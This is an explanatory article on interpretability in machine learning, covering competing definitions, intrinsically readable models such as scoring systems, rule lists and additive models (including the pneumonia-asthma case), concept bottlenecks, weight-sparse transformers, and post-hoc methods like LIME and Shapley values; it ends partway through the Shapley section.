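# Interpretability in machine learning: its meanings and its uses in AI safety

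## What does it mean to call a machine-learning model interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how or why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Researchers also use the word for work that aims at this understanding, such as building models simple enough to follow by hand, computing explanations for models that are already trained, and studying the numbers inside a neural network. These activities support different conclusions, so it matters which one a writer means.

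### Models, parameters and activations

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) writes this function as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine how the function turns inputs into outputs. During training, a program adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples well.

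A neural network is a model made of many small arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the result on. For example, a unit might have parameters 0.5 and −1 and use the common rule that a negative sum becomes zero. If it receives 5 and 2, the sum is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and it passes on 0.5. If it receives 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and it passes on 0. These results are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay the same. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text.

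People often call such networks black boxes. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, contrasts interpretable models with "black box" models, whose decision process is opaque even to experts. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, object that the phrase is not quite right, because researchers understand the mathematical operations and anyone who has the model can look up every parameter. But nobody can readily connect those millions or billions of numbers to concepts that people care about, or use them to explain why the network mistook a cat for a dog. Rudner and Toner contrast this with an aircraft autopilot that follows rules people wrote, such as lifting the nose if it drops. An engineer who reviews a flight can see which rule produced which movement.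 A deep network (one with many layers) usually has no single parameter that an engineer could point to in the same way.

The phrase does fit one case, proprietary models. Gambhir and colleagues put these at the uninterpretable end of their scale because outside users cannot inspect the function at all. The owner could solve this access problem by publishing the parameters, but the problem that Rudner and Toner describe would remain.

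### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples kept out of training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that they typically obtain these examples by splitting one dataset at random, so the test data resemble the training data but may not resemble the conditions in which people use the model. He cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the records because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less treatment, and the prediction would have become false. Because the prediction matched the records, further testing on them could not have exposed this danger.

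Lipton's other example is credit scoring. An applicant can raise their score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. FICO, which produces credit scores in the United States, cites interpretability as a reason for using a simple statistical model, but people game its scores anyway. A model that people can understand may still be unreliable once they change their behavior in response to it.

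Lipton argues from cases like these that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of training and testing fails to match the real consequences of using the model. Anyone can compute a test score from a model's predictions and the correct answers, however obscure the model's workings. So if people who already have the score still ask for an interpretation, they must want something that the score leaves out. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a quantity for training to maximise. The same reasoning counts against the common slogan that interpretability is necessary for trust, because if trust only meant confidence that a model is accurate, measuring its accuracy would be enough.

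Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar position through what they call incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem omits part of what people want. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do that for a requirement nobody has stated. Safety is one of their examples, because no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but leaves out whether patients will keep to the treatment.

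On this view, many systems need no interpretation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Either errors in such systems have no serious consequences, or people have studied and used the systems long enough to trust them despite their imperfections. Where a mismatch does exist, interpretation is not the only remedy, since Lipton suggests that better-designed training objectives could close part of the gap. The thesis also explains only why people want interpretability. Showing that a given method supplies what they want requires separate evidence.

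### Competing definitions

In 2016, Lipton found no agreed meaning of interpretability, and the definitions others have proposed differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability to explain something to a person or present it "in understandable terms". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's earlier definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, lists these alongside a definition by Kim and colleagues, the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions.

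Being able to predict a model's decisions can be separate from understanding their causes. A clerk who has watched a loan model for years may foresee nearly all its refusals without any idea of the calculation behind them. The model is interpretable to the clerk if the test is prediction, but not under Miller's definition, which requires understanding the cause of a decision. Someone may also know that one applicant was refused because of a missed payment and still be unable to predict the model's decision on the next one. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording is broad enough to include both kinds of understanding, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

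One advantage of prediction is that researchers can measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe an experiment in which people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant, people also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Lay volunteers can do such tasks, which keeps the cost down. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider trials on the real task stronger evidence, such as testing whether doctors diagnose patients better with the explanation than without it. The cheapest evaluations involve no people and instead use a measurable property, such as the number of variables in a model, as a proxy for interpretability. This is reasonable only if earlier experiments with people have linked that property to understanding.

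Writers also disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Miller treats the two words as synonyms and reserves "explanation" for cases where someone explains a decision explicitly, which is one way of achieving understanding. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* reports that Gilpin and colleagues treat interpretability as a part of explainability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. There, explainability concerns a system's mechanism, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what that means for the user.

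In a recent proposal from physics, Gambhir and colleagues define the terms in almost the opposite way. They call a model interpretable if its structure lets someone tell what the function or its parts represent, or describe roughly how outputs depend on inputs and parameters. They call it explainable if someone can connect what it has learned about the science to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity is both. It would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, because its form would be just as clear. Some formulas for the density of dark matter haloes (the invisible mass around galaxies) are interpretable but not explainable. Cosmologists know how each parameter shapes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

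Gambhir and colleagues hold that explanation in this sense always needs some interpretation first, because a scientist has to identify a part or behaviour of the model before relating it to anything known. Making that order explicit is useful in a science with a body of theory to compare against. Their scheme applies less easily to a hiring model, because hiring has no equivalent of the laws of physics. NIST discusses a model's mechanism under "explainability" and the physicists discuss it under "interpretability", so a reader who moves between the two documents has to swap the terms.

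*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions for use must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not define "interpret" or "explain", and it applies both words to the system's output. On a narrow reading, clear guidance on what a risk score means and when to distrust it might be enough, even if nobody understood how the system computed the score.

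These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

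### Lipton's scheme

Lipton asks that anyone who calls a model interpretable say in which sense. He sorts the senses into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works and can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training procedure. Post-hoc explanation covers any information people can extract from a model after training, whether or not it shows how the model works.

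Lipton calls a model simulatable, meaning transparent as a whole, if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. How long is reasonable is a matter of judgement, but human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within bounds. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a tree with about four thousand possible end points may need only twelve questions for any one input. A person could easily follow each decision without ever taking in the whole tree, so Lipton allows for two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work that a single output requires. He also concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. For example, a linear model (a weighted sum of its input variables) with thousands of variables can be harder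 to follow than a small neural network.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. This requirement rules out models that use anonymous or heavily processed variables as inputs.

Rudner and Toner's example of an easily understood model, one that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, shows both what decomposability offers and how a reader can take too much from it. With invented numbers, the model might be:

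salary = 12,000 + 400 × age + 2,500 × years of schooling

For a person aged 40 with 16 years of schooling, the model predicts a salary of 12,000 + 16,000 + 40,000 = 68,000. Anyone can check the sum, and each parameter has a plain meaning. One more year of age adds 400 to the prediction, and one more year of schooling adds 2,500. Rudner and Toner write that if the parameter for age were much higher than the one for schooling, the model would be predicting that age is the more important determinant of salary.

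A larger parameter does not necessarily mean a more important variable, because the size of a parameter depends on the unit of measurement. If we record age in months instead of years, the 40-year-old is 480 months old and the parameter for age falls from 400 to about 33.33. Their product is still 16,000, and every prediction stays the same. If we record age in decades, the parameter becomes 4,000, which is larger than the 2,500 for schooling. The apparent order of importance has reversed, even though the model has not changed.

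A fairer comparison considers how much each variable differs between people. In a workforce whose members typically differ by 12 years in age and one year in schooling, the age difference changes predicted salary by 4,800 and the schooling difference changes it by 2,500. Among young people who differ by 3 years in age and 4 in schooling, the figures are 1,200 and 10,000. A variable's importance therefore depends on the population as well as on the formula.

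Even the sign of a parameter can mislead. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its other variables indicate old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If people at high risk are more likely to have the vaccine, a model without those variables can associate vaccination with more flu. The weights also describe associations, which may not be causal. The 2,500 in the salary formula describes how predicted salaries differ between people with more and less schooling, but staying at school another year would not necessarily raise a person's salary.

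Lipton's remaining kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. When Lipton wrote, there was no such guarantee for deep networks. A person could understand the training procedure in this way without knowing what the finished model does with a particular input.

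Post-hoc explanations include verbal accounts of a decision, pictures of what parts of a network respond to, maps of the pixels that most affect an output, and lists of similar past cases. Lipton compares them to the explanations people give. People have none of the three kinds of transparency, since nobody can trace the calculations in a colleague's brain, but they can still give reasons for what they did. Others find these reasons useful, although the process that produces a decision and the process that explains it may be quite distinct. Post-hoc explanations are practical for machine learning because developers can keep an accurate but obscure model and add the explanation afterwards.

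The scheme also weakens the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need input variables that engineers have heavily transformed, which makes their parameters hard to interpret. A deep network can use nearly raw data, which people can recognise.

### Four distinctions

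Most of the disputes over methods turn on four distinctions, which cut across the definitions above.

Interpretability is intrinsic when it comes from the form of the model itself, as it does for the salary formula, short lists of rules, and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each variable. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, and the model it explains can be of any complexity.

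Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers the model's output on one input or on inputs close to it, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application. A global explanation describes the model over all its inputs. In the salary formula the two are the same, because a year of age adds 400 for everyone. In a neural network the effect of a small change can vary from one input to the next, so a user who has seen several local explanations cannot assume that the next will be similar. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of the important pixels.

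Methods also differ in the access they need. Input-output methods change what goes into a model and record what comes out, so they work even when the parameters are secret. Internal methods examine or alter the parameters and activations. The choice of method limits what a researcher can conclude, because different calculations can yield the same outputs. For example, one program might store the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, while another might multiply the numbers. Input-output tests cannot distinguish the two programs on problems within the table, although only the second can answer 13 × 13.

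The last distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Lipton illustrates the difference with a system by Krening and colleagues, in which one model learned to choose actions and a separate model learned to put the strategy into words. Because the researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, it could produce plausible sentences whether or not they described how the first model chose its actions. Lipton sees the same pattern in university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination by race or gender.

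Miller's review of research on human explanation helps to explain the gap. People rarely want the complete cause of an event. They expect one or two causes that show why it happened instead of something else, and they often leave that alternative unstated. To explain why a program labelled an image as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention six legs. Such an answer can be faithful but incomplete, and whoever selects the causes can choose the ones most likely to persuade. Miller accepts that a designer who wants users to trust a system might prefer a convincing explanation to the true one. He also distinguishes explanation from justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how it was made. A bank could justify refusing an applicant by pointing to their debts even if its model had never used them.

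Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. A printout of every multiplication in a network would be perfectly accurate, but it would not help a reader understand the network. Miller similarly argues that showing a lay user a chain of causes is not the same as explaining. According to *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft of NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* asked separately that explanations be meaningful to their users and that they correctly reflect how the system generated the output. NIST published the final version in September 2021. A survey of users can show whether an explanation is meaningful to them, but checking whether it is correct requires comparing it with the model.

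## What makes a model interpretable by construction?

An intrinsically interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is little doubt that the explanation is faithful. Designers get such a model by restricting what training can produce. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives examples such as using few variables, adding up separate contributions, or requiring that predicted risk never falls as a certain variable rises. She thinks the right restriction depends on the field, so she offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability.

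### Scoring systems, rule lists and trees

The salary formula had two variables. A real dataset may have hundreds, and ordinary training usually gives nearly all of them some weight. A sparse linear model sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Rudin describes the general aim as finding the model that minimises

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

where size is the number of variables, rules or end points, and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, training adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

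A scoring system is a sparse linear model with whole-number weights, which people can add up by hand. Rudin gives an example, built by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five terms. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other three terms add points for prior arrests. The predicted risk is 11.9% for a total of −1, 26.9% for a total of 0 and 50% for a total of 1. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests therefore has a predicted risk of 11.9%, compared with 50% for a 22-year-old with none.

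A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the output. Anyone can also follow a single path through a decision tree. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) notes that trees grow large when there are many variables and tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Practitioners often respond by combining many trees. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest takes a vote among its trees or averages their outputs. Combining trees improves accuracy, but the resulting model can contain a thousand trees, which is too many for a reader to follow.

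Short models are also hard to find. Rudin explains that older algorithms, which add conditions one at a time and then prune them, may end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Finding the best short list of conditions means ruling out an enormous number of alternatives. Better mathematics and faster code have made this practical for moderately sized problems.

### Additive models

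Rules and trees divide people at thresholds, so a patient of 64 may get a different answer from one of 65. A generalized additive model instead fits a curve to each variable and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability. The number b is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned during training. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added while the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. For a probability p, this is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics.

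To read a curve, we find the patient's value on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there is the variable's contribution. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive height therefore means the variable raises the patient's risk above the baseline. In their model of death from pneumonia, the curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

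Suppose the baseline is −2.197, a risk of 10%, and only age contributes to the total. An 86-year-old then has a total of −1.847, or a risk of about 14%. A fever adds one point to the total and raises the risk to 30%. For a 45-year-old, the same fever raises the risk from about 8% to 19%. The fever multiplies the odds by 2.72 for both patients, but it adds 16 percentage points to the older patient's risk and 11 to the younger one's. A reader who mistakes the curves for changes in probability will misjudge both patients' risk.

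The formula also assumes that the effect of one variable does not depend on another. Caruana and colleagues relax this assumption by adding terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. In their data, patients with cancer had the highest risk when young, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age. No sum of an age curve and a cancer curve can represent this pattern. Their 46 variables form 1,035 pairs, so the algorithm first fits the single curves, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps only the best. It kept ten pairs, which gave a model of 56 terms.

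### The pneumonia case

The misleading asthma pattern that Lipton cites came from a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

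The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana adds that people with asthma also tended to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, pneumonia patients with asthma have a much higher risk of dying than average.

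The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so looked safe. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy because anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

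Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by AAAS, the speaker says his group believes the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had thought to look for these patterns because the rule-based system had produced no rules about either condition.

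An expert can repair the asthma term in one step, by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero, so deleting one does not bias the total. Deletion only makes asthma neutral, though. An expert who wants a positive value has to supply it from medical knowledge, because the records contain few untreated patients with asthma. The repair may also lower the test score slightly, because the test patients received the same special care as the training patients.

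The readable model cost nothing in measured accuracy:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include the original neural network. Caruana and colleagues mention that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with the additive model with pairs.

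### Rudin's case for readable models

The 1990s team gave up accuracy to get a model it could read, but Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions rarely need to do so. She writes that when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful variables, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability improved accuracy there far more than the choice of algorithm did, because her team could read the models, notice errors in the data and correct them. She also objects to keeping an opaque model and adding a separate explanation, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

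Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list with the best balance of error and length, produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
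2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error on the Broward data. The list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see what the list omits. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

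The match with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex models than it appears. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The rule list therefore matched a secret questionnaire, which is easier than matching a large neural network. Equal accuracy also does not make either of them accurate enough to justify detaining someone. The first rule in the list treats young men differently from young women, though readers can at least see that rule and argue about it.

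Rudin's evidence from credit scoring is more relevant to the dispute. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model by her group won one of the prizes. She suggests that governments forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, because customers won't pay per use for a model as simple as a three-line rule list.

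### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin explains these results using what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable on a dataset. A finite dataset is not enough to identify a single best model. For example, if two models each get about 80% of 1,000 test cases right, chance could easily account for a gap of one or two percentage points between them. Many models with different forms may fall within that margin. Rudin argues that the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

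She presents this as a conjecture. As evidence, she notes that random forests, neural networks and other methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data despite their different forms, as they would if the set of accurate models were large. A large set is more likely to include a simple model, but it may not, because a task can have many good solutions that are all complicated. The argument therefore gives analysts a reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

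A large Rashomon set also limits what a reader can learn from any one member. Reading a rule list shows exactly how it reached its prediction about a particular defendant, but another list that is equally accurate overall might predict the opposite. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them.

### Large models, images and language

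Lipton warns that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees, like large linear models, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, supports his point. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 variables each, and it has 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to study as a whole.

Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Typically fewer than a hundred terms matter for any one patient. The list is exact because the contributions add up to the prediction, but it includes only the terms that matter for the patients someone examines. A dangerous curve for a rare condition could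 go unnoticed among the thousands of others. The pneumonia team found the problem with chest pain because it could look through all 56 terms in its model.

Nobody has found simple models that match neural networks on images or language. Seet and colleagues attribute this to the data. Each column of a medical table has its own meaning, regardless of the order of the columns, whereas the meaning of a pixel or a word depends on its neighbours. An additive model with one term per word has to score "not good" by adding its scores for "not" and "good". Adding terms for pairs of words would fix that phrase, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words at once. Seet and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the results they describe, in which boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables and lose to them on images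 and text.

For images, Rudin builds a readable step into the network. With Chen, Li and others, she added a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network then classifies the picture using a weighted sum of the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the originals. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the features that the layer compares, so a reader can see that two heads count as similar but not why.

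### Concept bottlenecks and what gets past them

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts the input into a score for each of a set of concepts that people have named. A second stage, often a weighted sum, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "yellow breast" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, and it penalises errors in either. If someone corrects a wrong concept score, the prediction changes accordingly.

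The design fails to the extent that its list of concepts is incomplete. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs, which reduces accuracy. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypasses the concepts. This restores accuracy, but the named concepts then explain only part of the answer. The side channel might also duplicate a named concept, in which case editing that concept's score would have less effect than expected. Designers try to prevent this by training the channel to exclude information the concepts already cover.

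Information can also pass through the concept scores themselves. If the score for "yellow breast" can take any value between 0 and 1, the first stage could encode something about the background in the difference between 0.80 and 0.83, and the second stage could learn to rely on that difference. The label would then correctly describe only part of what the score encodes.

### Networks with few connections

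Concept bottlenecks leave most of the network as opaque as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead restricted every part of the network. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on Python code. A transformer's weights, the parameters that connect one part to another, are normally almost all nonzero, so every unit affects many others. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

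They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that could do the task with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

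The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to where the quotation must close. Attention heads are components that bring forward information from earlier positions in the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute this average, so they predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The pneumonia team had likewise predicted a fault by reading its model's curves. But Gao's team chose the three circuits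 it studied closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks ease this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the most capable systems.

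Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of such a model people can understand without choosing a task first. They deleted single weights, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model passed reliably on new text. In a separate pair of models with the same design, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

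### A readable language model at larger scale

The largest recent attempt, Steerling-8B, again uses concepts. Guide Labs described this language model, which has 8 billion parameters, in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They then placed a concept layer between the main network and its output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from a remainder that the concepts do not cover.

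Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap combines the effect of the concept layer with the effect of less training. Their comparison of smaller models with and without the layer is a better test. Over a thousandfold range of computation, they found that the layer lowered performance slightly and that this penalty did not grow with scale. Both sets of results come from the model's developer.

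The concept layer takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based designs on a very small network. Its version of the Steerling design has 6.07 million parameters and the plain model has 4.21 million, so the additions make up about 31% of the total. The overhead seems to shrink as models grow. But a small concept layer also means that nearly all the computation happens before it, in an ordinary opaque network. The sum shows which concepts raised a word's score, but not why the network activated them.

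### Finding a flaw by reading and removing it by editing

Intrinsic methods appeal for safety because a person can find a fault without first seeing it cause harm, and then change the part responsible. The pneumonia model allowed both. The reader still has to recognise the fault, and asthma was easy because every doctor knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The same model shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also consider that the second may be an accident of the fitting. They could see the curve but still not know whether to correct it.

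An edit can also be incomplete. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma, so deleting the asthma term could leave part of the false reassurance in other terms. An expert can check those too, because the model shows every term. In Steerling-8B, a user can strengthen or suppress a named concept without retraining, which Madsen and colleagues present as a way to correct the model's behaviour. If the remainder not covered by named concepts also carries the unwanted pattern, suppressing the concept will not remove the pattern from there, and the remainder has no labels for the user to check.

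## How can a single decision of a trained model be explained?

Few developers build their models to be interpretable, so someone who wants to know why a network refused a particular application usually has to rely on a local post-hoc explanation. Most methods return an attribution, which scores each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the output. The methods define "contributed" differently, so two correctly computed attributions for the same decision can disagree.

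### LIME

LIME looks for a simple model that behaves like the complex one near a given input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need only the model's inputs and outputs. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. List the words in the document. The explanation will refer only to whether each word is present, even if the classifier represents text in some less readable way.
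2. Make many copies of the document and delete a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose at most K words, and fit a weighted sum of their presence or absence to the recorded outputs. Errors on the closest copies count most.

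The weights on the K words are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so using this cue raised the classifier's test score.

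A weighted sum of words or patches cannot express everything a model might do. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. The model may also be too irregular near the input for any weighted sum to fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the sampled copies and showing users the result. They consider LIME fairly robust to noise from the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

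### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the difference between a model's output and some reference output among the features. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to share a joint cost or gain. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For feature i, with n features in total, this gives

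φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of features, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

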